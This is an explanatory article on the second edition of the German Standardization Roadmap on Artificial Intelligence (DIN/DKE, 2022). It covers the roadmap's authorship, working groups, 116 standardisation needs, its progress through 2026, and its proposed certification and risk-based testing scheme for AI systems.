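# The German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence, Second Edition (2022)

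## What is the roadmap, and who wrote it?

DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is an advisory document of more than 400 pages on technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). DIN is Germany's general standards institute, and DKE is its counterpart for electrical engineering, electronics and information technology. They produced the roadmap on behalf of the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action. The first edition appeared in 2020, and the second in December 2022. The second edition describes existing standards and the bodies that write them. It also lists 116 standardisation needs, which are gaps that call for a standard, a specification or preparatory work. It makes six priority recommendations, the first of which is a certification programme for trustworthy AI.

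Companies don't have to follow the roadmap, and standards committees don't have to fill the gaps it lists. Its recommendations are mainly for industry, but also for standards and testing bodies, government, researchers and civil society. It is free to download in German or English.

### Standards, specifications and the three levels

A standard is a voluntary technical document that can specify the properties of a product, the requirements for a service, the steps of a procedure or the meaning of a term. Its authority comes from the way people agree on it. Manufacturers, consumers, trade unions, public authorities, researchers and test institutes send representatives to a committee of a recognised standards body, which works on the text until it reaches consensus.

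Developing a standard takes time, and some subjects are too new for one. For these subjects, standards institutes and other organisations publish specifications. According to DIN and DKE, specifications include technical reports, pre-standards, guidelines, industry consortium documents and the DIN SPEC, DIN's own format. A specification requires neither full consensus nor the participation of every interested group, so a few participants can finish one quickly.

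The distinction is easy to lose in translation. The German original, DIN and DKE's *Deutsche Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), uses the phrase "Normen und Standards". A German *Norm* is a standard in English, while a German *Standard*, when paired with *Norm*, is a specification. Even the German text does not always make this distinction, and its foreword uses "KI-Standards" for international AI standards in general.

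Standards are developed at national, European and international level. DIN has represented German interests since 1975 in CEN, the European standards committee, and in ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. DKE does the same in the electrotechnical bodies, CENELEC for Europe and IEC for the world. Most drafting now happens above the national level, so the national institutes form their country's position and send experts to argue for it.

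Suppose a German manufacturer wants a common method for measuring how well an image-recognition system works in bad light. It can apply to DIN for a standard, as anyone can. The proposal would most naturally go to the DIN/DKE Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which DIN founded in 2017 and turned into a joint body with DKE in late 2021. The committee's members, more than 80 experts from companies, research, government and civil society, would agree on a German position and send delegates to present it abroad. Matters specific to Europe, especially those connected with EU law, go to JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, while matters for the world market go to SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. In either committee, the German delegates have to persuade experts from other countries' institutes, and the final text may differ considerably from the German proposal.

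To follow this work, the German committee copies the structure of SC 42. It has five working groups, on foundations, data, trustworthiness, use cases and computational methods, and each matches one in the international committee. International standards can also become German ones. For example, the roadmap cites DIN EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products. The prefix shows that this is an international standard (ISO/IEC) that the European bodies (EN) and then DIN adopted.

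CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in spring 2021. According to DIN and DKE, they acted on a European Commission white paper and the first edition of the German roadmap. The second edition directs much of its advice to this committee. In 2022 Germany held the chair and Denmark ran the secretariat. The committee had working groups for operational, engineering and societal questions, though the societal group had no convenor. Temporary groups were looking at data quality, risk management, trustworthiness and the environmental footprint of AI.

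SC 42, which ISO and IEC founded in 2017 under American leadership, was further along than JTC 21. By late 2022 it had 35 member countries, 15 observers, 14 publications and 25 projects under way. DIN and DKE call all 14 publications international standards, but several of the examples they give, on the robustness of neural networks, use cases and ethical concerns, are technical reports, which DIN and DKE's own definition classes as specifications. Germany had less influence in SC 42 than in JTC 21, and shared the secretariats of the working groups with China, Ireland and Japan.

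Work at the European level became urgent because of the AI Act, a regulation that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU institutions were still negotiating when the roadmap appeared. The draft sorts AI systems by risk and applies its main technical requirements to "high-risk" systems. It states those requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies that follow these standards are legally presumed to meet the requirements.

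### From the AI strategy to the second edition

The idea of a roadmap is older than the draft Act. In November 2018 the German government adopted a national AI strategy to make the country a leading location for AI and keep it competitive with the United States and China. One measure was a roadmap on AI standards, a joint project with DIN. The strategy also called for a review of whether existing standards suit AI, and for standards that machines can read and interpret. When the government updated the strategy at the end of 2020, it raised the budget up to 2025 from three billion to five billion euros and named the roadmap as the basis for a programme of concrete standards projects.

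DIN and DKE began the first edition at the end of 2019 for the economics ministry and presented it in November 2020 at the Digital Summit, the federal government's conference on digital policy. More than 300 experts set out 78 recommendations and needs under seven topics: basic topics, ethics, quality and certification, IT security, industrial automation, mobility and logistics, and medicine. This total isn't directly comparable with the second edition's 116, which counts only needs.

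In May 2021, a month after the European Commission published its draft AI Act, a new Coordination Group on AI Standardization and Conformity took over from the first edition's steering group. The ministries of economics, research and labour gave it its mandate. The group is responsible for the roadmap's content and direction, pushes for its implementation and serves as a general contact point for AI standards in Germany.

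Work on the second edition started on 20 January 2022 with an online event. DIN's press release *Standardization Roadmap AI* (2022) put attendance at around 600 and invited AI experts to register for the working groups by 30 January. Robert Habeck, then economics minister and vice chancellor, received the finished document at the Digital Summit on 9 December 2022, according to DIN's *Second edition of the German Standardization Roadmap AI*. A public presentation followed on 26 January 2023, and more than 900 people watched the livestream, according to DIN's event page, *Standardization Roadmap AI*.

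DIN and DKE say they published a new edition so soon after the first because AI research and industrial use were moving quickly and regulation was coming. The second edition builds on the first but can be used without it.

### Who took part

More than 570 volunteer experts contributed to the roadmap. They came from large and small companies, universities, research institutes, associations, trade unions, public bodies and foundations. Not all of them wrote text; the roadmap lists its authors separately from other working-group members.

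Nine working groups wrote the roadmap entirely online, on a DIN platform. Four dealt with questions that arise in every industry and five with particular sectors.

| Working group | Institutions of its heads | Relation to the first edition |
|---|---|---|
| Basic topics | Microsoft Deutschland; neurocat | Continued, now including ethics |
| Security and safety | Fraunhofer IESE; neurocat | Continued from IT security, with a wider scope |
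| Testing and certification | Fraunhofer IAIS; Federal Office for Information Security | Continued |
| Sociotechnical systems | Chemistree; REFA-Institut; Bertelsmann Stiftung | New |
| Industrial automation | Hekuma | Continued |
| Mobility | Fraunhofer IKS; German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence | Continued |
| Medicine | Fraunhofer HHI; TÜV AI Lab | Continued |
| Financial services | Deutsche Bank | New |
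| Energy and environment | OFFIS; RWTH Aachen University | New |

"Sociotechnical" refers to AI together with the people and organisations around it, including how employees work with a system, who supervises it, and what a company has to change to use it. Ethics had its own heading in the first edition but is part of the basic topics in the second.

Most groups described the current state of their field, then the requirements and difficulties, and finally the missing standards. The second edition relies more on worked cases than on general reflection. The medical group, for example, examined AI analysis of dental X-rays for caries, an AI-based ventilator in intensive care and software that measures the volume of brain regions, and based its standardisation needs on what each would require.

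The heads of the groups reported regularly to the Coordination Group and to a supporting panel of 24 experts. The Coordination Group had 17 members. Seven represented business associations, including those of the electrical, machinery, car and internet industries; three of these also worked for Siemens Healthineers, IBM and Bosch. Four came from research institutes and a national AI platform, two from DIN and DKE, and two from the economics and research ministries. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, and Superrr Lab, the only civil-society organisation in the group, had one seat each.

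The Coordination Group adopted the six recommendations by consensus in a closed meeting with the 16 working-group heads. Many people helped identify the 116 needs, but about thirty, most of them from industry and research, made the final choice of priorities. DIN and DKE themselves concede that the sociotechnical perspective is underrepresented in standards work, and they ask for more balanced participation, for example from science and civil society.

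Some participants also stood to gain from the advice. The TÜV Association, which represents testing and inspection companies, had a seat in the Coordination Group, and TÜV AI Lab co-led the group on medicine. A certification programme for AI would bring such companies business. This is ordinary in standards work, where the people who know how to test a product usually also sell the tests, but it matters here because the roadmap puts certification first.

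### What it was meant to do

DIN and DKE set the roadmap two main tasks. The first was to describe the environment in which AI standards are developed, with an overview of what already exists. The second was to identify what is missing and recommend action. They call the roadmap a "living document", open to regular revision.

The AI Act changed the roadmap's assignment between the two editions, as two later progress brochures from DIN show. *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der ersten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024) lists six aims for the first edition, none of which concerns the Act, because the Commission had not yet proposed it. *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024) lists five aims for the second edition, including support for implementing the Act. Both lists include recruiting AI specialists for committee work and strengthening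 Germany's presence in international committees.

The roadmap also has a clear commercial purpose. DIN and DKE want to establish "AI – Made in Germany" as a strong brand, and Habeck's greeting at the front of the document includes the phrase "globally recognized seal of approval for a trustworthy technology". The reasoning is that whoever helps write the technical rules of a world market gains a head start in it, and that China and the United States have already understood this. Small and medium-sized companies should benefit in particular, because common interfaces and uniform requirements make foreign markets easier to enter. In support, DIN and DKE cite an estimate that standards bring economic benefits of about 17 billion euros a year, but that figure covers standards in general, so it cannot show what AI standards would be worth.

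In the foreword, the AI researcher Wolfgang Wahlster and DIN's chairman Christoph Winterhalter also hope that standards will make the "often critical public debate on AI risks" more objective, so that company managers invest more in the technology. Throughout, the roadmap aims both to protect the public and to promote sales. It presents these aims as compatible, on the grounds that customers will buy AI they have reason to trust.

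DIN and DKE took their definition of AI from ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard on AI terms and concepts, instead of writing their own. The standard defines an AI system as a constructed system that generates results such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, and "AI" on its own as the discipline that researches and develops such systems. According to the standard, these systems take in information through sensors or human input and can run under varying degrees of human control. Some draw on several sources of information, and some retrain themselves on new data.

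The Commission's draft AI Act used similar words about results and human objectives, but it limited the term to software built with techniques from an annexed list: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The Commission would have the power to update that list as technology changed. The ISO/IEC definition names no techniques, which suits a document about standards for many industries. The roadmap and the draft law therefore defined AI in similar terms but with different scope, and the legal definition could still change.

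## Which standards did the roadmap ask for, and which were produced?

The 116 needs fall under nine topics, one for each working group. Four of the topics cut across industries. One of these, "basic topics," includes terms, classifications, ethics and data quality, along with technologies that many sectors share, such as language processing and imaging sensors. "Security and safety," which translates the single German word *Sicherheit*, covers protecting people from faulty AI systems and the systems' data from misuse. Testing and certification concerns quality criteria and repeatable test methods. The sociotechnical topic places particular emphasis on small and medium-sized companies, which find it especially hard to adopt AI.

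The other five topics are sectors. In industrial automation, much of the interest is in data models for digital twins, digital copies of machines or plants. Mobility ranges from automated vehicles to traffic control, and medicine from diagnosis to everyday care. Energy and environment includes smart grids and AI's own consumption of resources. For financial services, DIN's *German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence (2nd Edition)*, a short summary of the roadmap, mostly poses questions: whether a model of customer behaviour could leak data, which data may go into a decision model, and when a company has enough information to decide fairly. On safety, DIN concedes that proving that autonomous AI systems pose no risk to life and limb is still a challenge.

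### From 116 needs to 122 items

Many of the needs call for a standard, but some call for research or a change in the law. In its progress brochure of 4 December 2024, DIN tracks the 116 needs and the six overarching recommendations, 122 items in total. It assigns 88 of the needs to standards bodies, 14 to researchers and nine to legislators, and treats the remaining five as notes. DIN also describes the six recommendations in the brochure as additional to the 122, but the categories add up to 122 only if the six are included.

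In April 2024 DIN assigned 85 of the roadmap's needs to standards bodies and 18 to research. By July the figures were 89 and 14. The research needs concern subjects that are partly still too unsettled for a standard, and research projects are supposed to feed their results into standards work early. The measures for the nine political needs so far are a position paper and talks with policymakers in Germany and Europe.

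DIN sorts the 88 needs for standards bodies into six statuses, from "not yet dealt with" to "implemented". In December 2024, two years after publication, no status covered more than 35% of them, so at most 31 were fully implemented. For at least two needs, DIN had decided against implementation. At most six of the 14 research needs were complete.

### Data for training and testing

Besides the certification programme, their top priority, DIN and DKE make recommendations on data, human involvement, medicine, mobility and sustainable design.

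An AI system needs data for both training and systematic testing. DIN and DKE regard access to suitable datasets as a strategic advantage for German companies, especially start-ups. Testing is most demanding for systems that operate in an open world, such as cars on public roads, because the tests have to cover rare situations. Real recordings of these situations are scarce, so synthetic data is an important part of the plan.

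DIN and DKE recommend that the public sector support infrastructures that collect, check and describe datasets and make them available, either openly or through a marketplace. These should build on existing projects where possible, such as Gaia-X, a European initiative for shared data infrastructure. Medical AI might need special datasets for official approval. DIN and DKE also want tools that find the parts of a dataset on which a system performs badly, so that developers can generate synthetic data for those cases. Standards bodies would write the quality rules, which could ensure that a dataset is representative, complete, error-free and balanced. The German government would provide the resources for experts to take part.

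Work on the documents for this recommendation went fairly well. DIN's lists include the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning, which DIN marked as a draft in July 2024 but not in October, and a planned technical report on synthetic data, ISO/IEC TR 42103. The brochures list no new data infrastructure under this heading, although that was probably the more expensive part of the request.

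### People as part of the system

The draft AI Act required human oversight and transparency for high-risk systems, including a "stop button" that a person can press, but it left practical questions open. A doctor, a patient and an inspector need different information about the same system, and the person with the stop button has to be able to tell when to press it. DIN and DKE want developers to start from such human requirements and choose technology that meets them. Companies would also have to decide whom to involve, make ethical questions measurable during development, and train their staff.

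The roadmap asks funding agencies to pay for "lighthouse" projects, which are large demonstration projects that test how affected people can take part in every phase of an AI system's life. It asks standards bodies to write standards on human oversight and transparency in time for the EU AI Act. It also asks policymakers to recruit sociotechnical experts and to work with the standards organisations to make participation more balanced. Participation in the roadmap itself was uneven. By DIN's count, 49% of contributors came from companies and 2% from trade unions and cooperatives.

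No standard or project on DIN's lists directly addresses this recommendation. As of December 2024, DIN reported only that a committee on ergonomics in work and product design was discussing it, with no draft standard or lighthouse project. Some other work is related, such as DIN SPEC 91528 on transparency requirements for AI systems, but DIN lists that under mobility.

### Medical systems that keep learning

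The medical recommendation concerns a conflict between improving a system and proving that it is safe. One case the medical group studied was software that looks for caries in dental X-rays. If dentists correct its mistakes and the manufacturer retrains the model on the corrections, the new version may find more cavities overall, yet miss some that the old version found. The evidence behind the original approval covers only the old version.

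Under the draft AI Act, as DIN and DKE describe it, a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a member state) could certify a high-risk system. The manufacturer would then need that body's approval for any change that could affect the system's conformity or intended purpose, which could easily include retraining. A manufacturer that retrained its model every month might have to seek approval each time. For medical devices, the EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires clinical validation. This would give the manufacturer a reason to save up improvements, or to leave a known error in place until the next large update.

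Under the proposed "agile" release process, part of the examination would take place before any update, when the parties would set boundary conditions for automatic release. For the X-ray software, these might include a minimum detection rate. After each update, a validation procedure would test the new model against safety goals specific to its medical use. A model that passed could go into service without a new assessment of the whole system, while a failed model would presumably stay out of service or go through the full procedure.

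If the validation procedure misses a certain kind of error, it will miss it in every update, and DIN and DKE accept that the procedure may itself need validation. Data is also a difficulty, because nobody can determine in advance which data a continually learning system will need, or how much, and any data it has already used may matter later. The manufacturer usually can't simply hand over all this data, so an auditor may be unable to trace why the model changed.

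The roadmap covers two ways of updating a system. A manufacturer can release updates in stages and test each one, or a system can learn locally and adapt to a region, a hospital or even a group of patients. The agile process seems to suit staged updates better. With local learning, two hospitals that start with the same software may soon be running different models, and evidence from one is then of little use in assessing the other.

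DIN and DKE ask for a publicly funded lighthouse project with four parts: medical imaging, cancer detection, automated intensive care, and the detection and treatment of sepsis. Hospitals, research institutes, manufacturers, IT companies, testing firms and standards organisations would work together on each part. A project office would turn the results into standards and test methods.

DIN has since founded a committee on AI in medicine and health care. The committee also represents Germany in a joint international group on AI in health informatics, according to *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of DIN's information technology committee. In December 2024, DIN listed six documents under the recommendation, all unfinished. One concerns the annotation and processing of dental data, which fits the X-ray case, but judging by their titles, none deals specifically with medical systems that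 keep learning. DIN also lists a project called AICRIS, which is probably broader than the medical programme the roadmap described, because it also appears under certification and mobility.

### Safety in mobility

An automated vehicle affects its surroundings while reacting to them, as do the other road users around it, and its malfunctions can injure people. The draft AI Act named the qualities such a system should have, including robustness and transparency, but DIN and DKE found that developers still lacked concrete methods for achieving and proving them throughout a system's life.

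For vehicles, the roadmap recommends a catalogue of best practices for development, testing and monitoring in operation. It also calls for standards that let an independent third party check the evidence, and minimum requirements that define which remaining risks are intolerable. The safeguards required would depend on the application's risk class and on the "socially accepted residual risk", which the recommendation doesn't define. Type approval, the official permission for a vehicle model, would become "dynamic" so that it could account for changes in a system after its sale. Unlike the medical recommendation, this one names no ministry, partners or project structure.

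It nevertheless has the longest list of results. In December 2024 DIN listed eleven documents for it, six of them finished. Most cover general subjects such as functional safety, explainability and uncertainty in machine learning. Only ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles, is specific to transport. DIN's list of newly started projects has more on mobility, including a specification of metadata for traffic scenes and three on railways, but DIN doesn't place these under the recommendation.

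In February 2024, DIN attributed several research projects to needs identified in the roadmap's first edition, among them safe.trAIn, on AI for driverless trains, and KI-Absicherung, on the safety of AI in automated driving.

### Shared data and sustainable design

AI systems increasingly combine data from sectors that used to keep their data separate. A system that plans a building's energy use, for example, may need data from materials science, construction and the power grid, which may each use different formats and terms. DIN and DKE want common data standards, along with models that can represent changing conditions.

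They propose five pilot projects:

- a common terminology for materials science and construction, for use in judging energy efficiency and environmental impact;
- a format in which any industry can report the energy and resources behind its goods and services;
- a method for assessing the running time, accuracy and sustainability of AI systems;
- a dynamic version of the reference models for smart factories and smart grids;
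- a way of calculating the carbon emissions of electricity that takes account of where and when it is generated.

In the electricity project, "dynamic" refers to hourly and regional emissions figures. Emissions per kilowatt-hour vary with wind and sunshine, which an annual average hides. With the dynamic figures, an AI system could shift work to cleaner hours. DIN and DKE wanted four of the five projects, all but the one on reference models, to begin in the first half of 2023. That left about six months to find partners and, in several cases, money from the economics or environment ministry.

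The list of results has changed more than any other. In April 2024 DIN listed three texts on life-cycle assessment, the calculation of a product's environmental or social effects from raw material to disposal, but none was specifically about AI. By October DIN had replaced them with nine other documents, including several on sustainable AI. DIN seems to have searched for existing work that matched the recommendation, since a project set up to carry it out would have been on the list from the start.

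Two of the nine have since progressed. In 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies the information that people may need about an AI system. DIN (2026) dates the German edition to July 2026. ISO/IEC 42102, a framework for describing AI methods and capabilities, was still a draft when DIN released it in German and English on 12 June 2026 (DIN, 2026).

### Did the roadmap cause these projects?

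The table shows the documents and projects that DIN listed under each recommendation in December 2024.

| Recommendation | Finished | Unfinished or under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | None | ISO/IEC 42006; AICRIS project |
| Data | ISO/IEC 5259 series | ISO/IEC TR 42103 |
| People in the system | None | Committee discussion |
| Medicine | None | ISO/IEC TR 18988; ISO/IEC 42006; ISO 18374; ISO/IEC TS 17847; DIN SPEC 92006; CEN/CLC/TR 17894; AICRIS project |
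| Mobility | ISO/IEC TS 8200; ISO/IEC TR 5469; ISO/PAS 8800; VDE-AR-E 2842-61-2; DIN SPEC 92005; DIN SPEC 92001-3 | ISO/IEC 42006; CEN/CLC/TR 17894; DIN SPEC 92006; DIN SPEC 91528; a European draft from JTC 21; AICRIS project |
| Shared data and sustainability | DIN EN ISO/IEC 22989; DIN CEN ISO/TS 14071; DIN SPEC 91474 | ISO/IEC 12792; ISO/IEC 42102; ISO/IEC TR 20226; DIN SPEC 35812; two European drafts from JTC 21 |

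The table lists 25 documents, counting repeated entries once and the ISO/IEC 5259 series as one document. Ten of them were finished.

The roadmap can't have prompted all of these standards. VDE-AR-E 2842-61-2, a German rule on the trustworthiness of autonomous systems, dates from June 2021, eighteen months before the roadmap appeared. DIN and DKE took their definition of AI from ISO/IEC 22989; only its adoption as a European and German standard came later. ISO/TS 14071, the specification on life-cycle assessment, dates from 2014.

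The roadmap probably didn't prompt most of the international documents either. International standards commonly take about three years, and SC 42 already had 25 projects under way when the roadmap came out. Work on a technical report that was complete by April 2024, such as ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety, had almost certainly started before the roadmap. German experts may still have used the roadmap to argue for particular changes to these texts, but a list of titles can't show that.

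The German specifications are more likely to have come from the roadmap. DIN lists twelve of them as new projects that address, among other things, the needs the roadmap identified. One is DIN SPEC 91512-1, on the fairness of AI in the financial sector, which takes up a question the roadmap raised about lending and other financial decisions. Another, DIN SPEC 92001-3 on explainability, is the third part of an existing series, so its link to the roadmap is less clear. The most direct, though more modest, result is three temporary groups that DIN reported in April 2024. They were meant to define the roadmap's needs more precisely, and covered attacks on AI systems and defences against them, IT security, and the validation of models.

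DIN defines implementation broadly enough to include older projects. According to DIN's *Implementation of Results (Roadmap 2nd edition)* (2023), the work that began in January 2023 aimed to adapt or supplement existing standards as well as write new ones. One user group, on trustworthy cloud-based AI services, appears in the progress brochures for both editions. Building on existing standards is sensible because it avoids duplication, but it means that the lists show how far the world's standards bodies had covered the roadmap's subjects rather than what the roadmap achieved.

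It is hard to tell how much credit the roadmap deserves for later work. In 2025, for example, DIN founded a committee on resource-efficient software and AI, a subject close to the roadmap's recommendation on sustainable design. DIN attributes the committee to a nationally held ISO consultation and funding from the economics ministry, and doesn't mention the roadmap when explaining its origin.

### New experts, but no new edition

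By December 2024, DIN had brought 346 AI experts into standards work while implementing the roadmap, up from 247 in April. Of these, 85 joined standards committees and 261 joined working groups, such as those that write a DIN SPEC. The 85 may matter more in the long run, because the committees decide Germany's position in international standards work. For the first edition, DIN had counted 181 new experts by February 2024, but it doesn't say whether some people are counted in both totals.

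The joint AI committee of DIN and DKE has also grown busier. In 2024 it set up four working groups, on foundations and conformity, data, trustworthiness, and applications. DIN's stated reason was that the committee had many projects and experts with differing interests. The groups met 35 times in 2025.

There is no sign of a third edition, although DIN and DKE called the roadmap a living document. DKE's web page on the project, *Artificial Intelligence Standardization Roadmap* (2022), still presented the second edition as the latest in April 2026, as did DIN's page in July. SC 42 has an international advisory group on roadmaps for AI standards, and the German joint committee follows its work, but the group doesn't replace the German roadmap.

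## How would the roadmap have AI systems tested and certified?

The roadmap's top priority, Recommendation 1, is a "horizontal" programme for assessing and certifying AI systems. Its criteria and test methods would apply in every industry, unlike "vertical" standards, which cover a single sector, such as medicine. DIN and DKE argue that claims about an AI system's trustworthiness are unreliable without good test methods, so companies and the public can't tell which systems deserve acceptance, and that this could hold back the industry's growth.

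Under the recommendation, the federal government would pay for a certification procedure that fits into the existing one for products, services and organisations. It would also fund research and pay for experts to take the results to standards committees. The national standards organisations would manage the programme jointly with the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity authority.

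### What testers would examine

DIN and DKE divide trustworthiness into six dimensions.

| Dimension | What testers would look at |
|---|---|
| Data quality and management | Correct annotation, relevant and trustworthy sources, rules on access |
| Fairness | Unjustified unequal treatment, in both the training data and the output |
| Autonomy and control | Whether people keep enough control for the use in question, and know enough to exercise it |
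| Transparency | Whether results are reproducible, and whether people can understand the system and the factors behind a result |
| Reliability | Correct output, estimates of uncertainty, robustness against attacks, errors and unexpected situations |
| Safety, security and privacy | Protection of people, of the system and of personal data |

A system can't always do well on all of these at once. For example, publishing details of how it works makes it more transparent but may help attackers. Goals within a single dimension can conflict too. A bank checking payments for fraud could aim to flag the same share of payments in two groups of customers, or to have the same error rates in both. If fraud is more common in one group, no useful detector can do both.

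The certification programme would test AI systems against the law and technical specifications, but not on ethical questions. DIN and DKE accept that measures of fairness conflict, so someone outside the programme, such as a legislator or a sector's standards committee, would have to choose one before testers could apply it.

### Who does the testing

Conformity assessment comes in three types, depending on who carries it out. In a first-party assessment, a provider examines its own system. In a second-party assessment, a buyer or someone else with an interest in using the system examines it. In a third-party assessment, an independent body examines it, and only this type can lead to certification. The law determines when a provider may assess itself, but the technical requirements should be the same for all three types. DIN and DKE call this the neutrality principle.

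The standards behind these assessments fall into numbered levels. Level 5 covers the requirements for the AI system, such as how accurate it has to be. Level 4 covers the methods for testing whether the system meets them. Level 3 covers the assessors, with separate standards for testing laboratories, inspection bodies and certification bodies. An accreditation body, DAkkS in Germany, checks that the assessors are competent and impartial.

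DIN and DKE insist that committees put requirements and test methods in separate standards. If a standard defined a "robust" system as one that passes a particular laboratory test, and researchers later found a better test, the committee would have to change the requirement as well as the method. With separate standards, it could replace the test alone. Separation also makes it clearer what the manufacturer has to achieve and what the assessor has to check. Several laboratories can evaluate a test method by applying it to the same system and comparing their results.

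Assessors can also certify an organisation instead of a product. ISO/IEC 42001, still in development when the roadmap appeared, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the processes, roles and responsibilities through which a company develops or uses AI. DIN's German draft of the 2023 standard has chapters on leadership, AI policy, roles and planning for risks. An auditor checks whether the company has suitable processes and follows them.

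A management system certificate is useful but weak evidence about any one product, because a company with sensible processes can still release a poor model, and a small firm may build an excellent one without a formal management system. Management system standards also let companies design their own structures, so two certified companies may work quite differently. Recommendation 1 covers products, systems and management systems, but most of the testing chapter deals with the AI systems themselves.

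### From risks to requirements

AI components rarely work alone. DIN and DKE give the example of a system that detects credit card fraud. A card operator supplies transaction data, an AI provider's learning system derives rules from the data, and a bank's expert system uses the rules to flag suspicious payments as they happen. The operator is responsible for the quality of the training and test data, and the provider for the quality of the rules. The bank is responsible to its customers for the whole process. According to DIN and DKE, contracts between such partners usually can't cover the AI requirements in enough detail, so testers have to examine each module and combine the results.

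For this they propose a risk procedure, which begins with the whole technical system and its surroundings:

1. The assessors list hazards, which are events that make the whole system deviate from its specified behaviour. They start from a general list and add the hazards of the particular use.
2. They estimate how often each hazard would occur and how much damage it would do, and assign each risk to a category.
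3. They turn the risks into minimum requirements, first for the system as a whole and then for each AI component.
4. They test the components against these requirements.
5. They trace the results back along the same path to see whether the original risks are under control.

The first two steps follow ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk management. DIN's *Leitlinien für Risikomanagement* (2025) is its German version. The company also has to decide whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept each risk. In German, the word *Risikoanalyse* often covers both this decision and the analysis, but DIN and DKE want evaluators to keep the two separate.

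The roadmap gives no figures for the fraud system, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the bank handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The provider's rules catch 95% of the fraud and wrongly flag 1% of the legitimate payments. Each day, the bank would catch 950 fraudulent payments and get 9,990 false alarms.

Each partner could still pass a test of its own part. The operator's data are complete and correctly labelled. The provider designed the rules for banks whose staff review every flagged payment, and a false-alarm rate of 1% is acceptable for those banks. The bank's software applies the rules without error. But this bank blocks flagged payments automatically, so almost 10,000 legitimate payments a day fail. A mismatch between the operator's cardholders and the bank's customers could do similar harm, and it isn't obvious which partner's test would reveal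 it.

Under the risk procedure, the assessors would start with the hazard, a wrongly blocked payment. If the bank could tolerate about 2,000 of these a day, the rules would need a false-alarm rate of no more than 0.2%. The operator's test data would need enough legitimate payments of every common kind to measure a rate that low. The provider's rules would now fail. The assessors could trace this failure to the risk that was still open and report it to the bank, which could then ask for better rules or have its staff review the flagged payments.

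The procedure is harder to apply when the provider doesn't know its customers. DIN and DKE note that companies increasingly sell AI as a "blank", a general service that each buyer adapts. The provider then has to guess the requirements it tests against, and the buyer has to do much of the work.

### Effective safeguards and correct ones

Once the assessors have the requirements, they need to examine the safeguards meant to meet them. DIN and DKE distinguish between a safeguard's correctness and its effectiveness. For example, the bank might have its staff review every flagged payment above 500 euros. This safeguard is correct if the software sends all of these payments to the staff, and effective if the staff can tell fraud from an ordinary purchase in the time they have. A correct safeguard could still be ineffective if reviewers had only ten seconds for each case.

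Testers would judge effectiveness by analysing whether a mechanism suits its purpose, how strong it is, how it interacts with other mechanisms and where the design is weak. Once the system is in use, they would also analyse the repeat tests, since a model that keeps learning may come to differ from the version they examined. Correctness tests would cover the system's requirements, architecture, detailed specification and finished product, as well as the developer's working environment and later delivery, operation and shutdown.

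DIN and DKE propose testing correctness in grades modelled on the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating IT security. The Common Criteria have seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), each building on the one below. At EAL1, evaluators test only a product's functions, and at EAL2 they also test its structure. EAL3 adds methodical testing, and EAL4 adds methodical design and review. From EAL5, the developer must describe the design semi-formally, in a restricted notation with fixed meanings. EAL6 adds semi-formal verification of the design, and EAL7 requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design meets its specification.

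The level measures how thoroughly a product is examined, not how much it can do. A simple product at EAL6 may have fewer safeguards than a complex one at EAL2, but there is better evidence that its safeguards work as specified.

It isn't clear how far up this scale an AI system could go. A formal proof needs an exact specification, and nobody can write one that covers every form of card fraud. DIN and DKE don't discuss this difficulty, though they say that every level would need separate criteria for design and operation.

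### Gaps in the test methods

DIN and DKE say that work on recommendation 1 could begin immediately because the experts had already done considerable preliminary work. However, the roadmap's list of needs suggests that much of the programme still had to be developed.

On reliability, for example, the draft AI Act required high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but DIN and DKE admit that nobody had translated this into measurements and target values. Doing so requires knowledge of the particular use. Security testers could attack at least some kinds of model and measure how well they held up, but they also lacked reference values to judge whether the result was good.

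Methods for explaining AI decisions were in a worse state. Many exist, such as those that highlight the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis. But researchers rarely specify what a user may safely conclude from the highlighting, and DIN and DKE describe the usual validation as "qualitative, subjective, and circular". Need 03-01 therefore calls for formal requirements for explanation methods.

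The roadmap calls for test data in which the correct explanation is known in advance (Need 03-02). For example, a researcher could generate artificial card payments in which fraud depends only on the amount and the country. A good explanation method should then identify these two factors and leave out the time of day. Until such checks exist, testers who use an explanation method to examine a model don't know how accurate the method is.

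Under Need 03-03, the roadmap recommends a standard and guidance on how to turn the risks of a whole system into requirements for its AI components. This step exposed the fault in the fraud example, and in 2022 there was no agreed way to do it. Combining component test results to assess the whole system was also an unsolved problem, since the recommendation lists "the composition of test results" among its research topics. DIN and DKE had good reasons to reject separate component passes as proof that the whole system is trustworthy, but they didn't yet have a method to replace them.

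### Can one scheme fit every use?

One objection to a horizontal programme is that AI systems have too little in common. A false-alarm rate that is acceptable in a spam filter would be intolerable in a system that blocks payments, and a car's camera and a credit model fail in largely different ways.

DIN and DKE propose combining general tests with sector-specific ones. The general tests would establish facts about a component, such as how accurately a diagnostic system assigns X-rays to diseases. Experts in the sector would then decide whether the system is accurate enough to support a radiologist. In its summary of the roadmap, DIN likewise describes a cross-industry quality standard as a basis for further tests and certifications in each industry.

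This addresses much of the objection. With common terms, measurement methods and rules for assessors, sectors would not each have to invent their own, and a company that sells to several industries would have fewer schemes to deal with. The approach also suits systems with many parts. For example, speech recognition may combine a microphone, a statistical model and a neural network, and the same combination can be used in a car, a hospital or a call centre.

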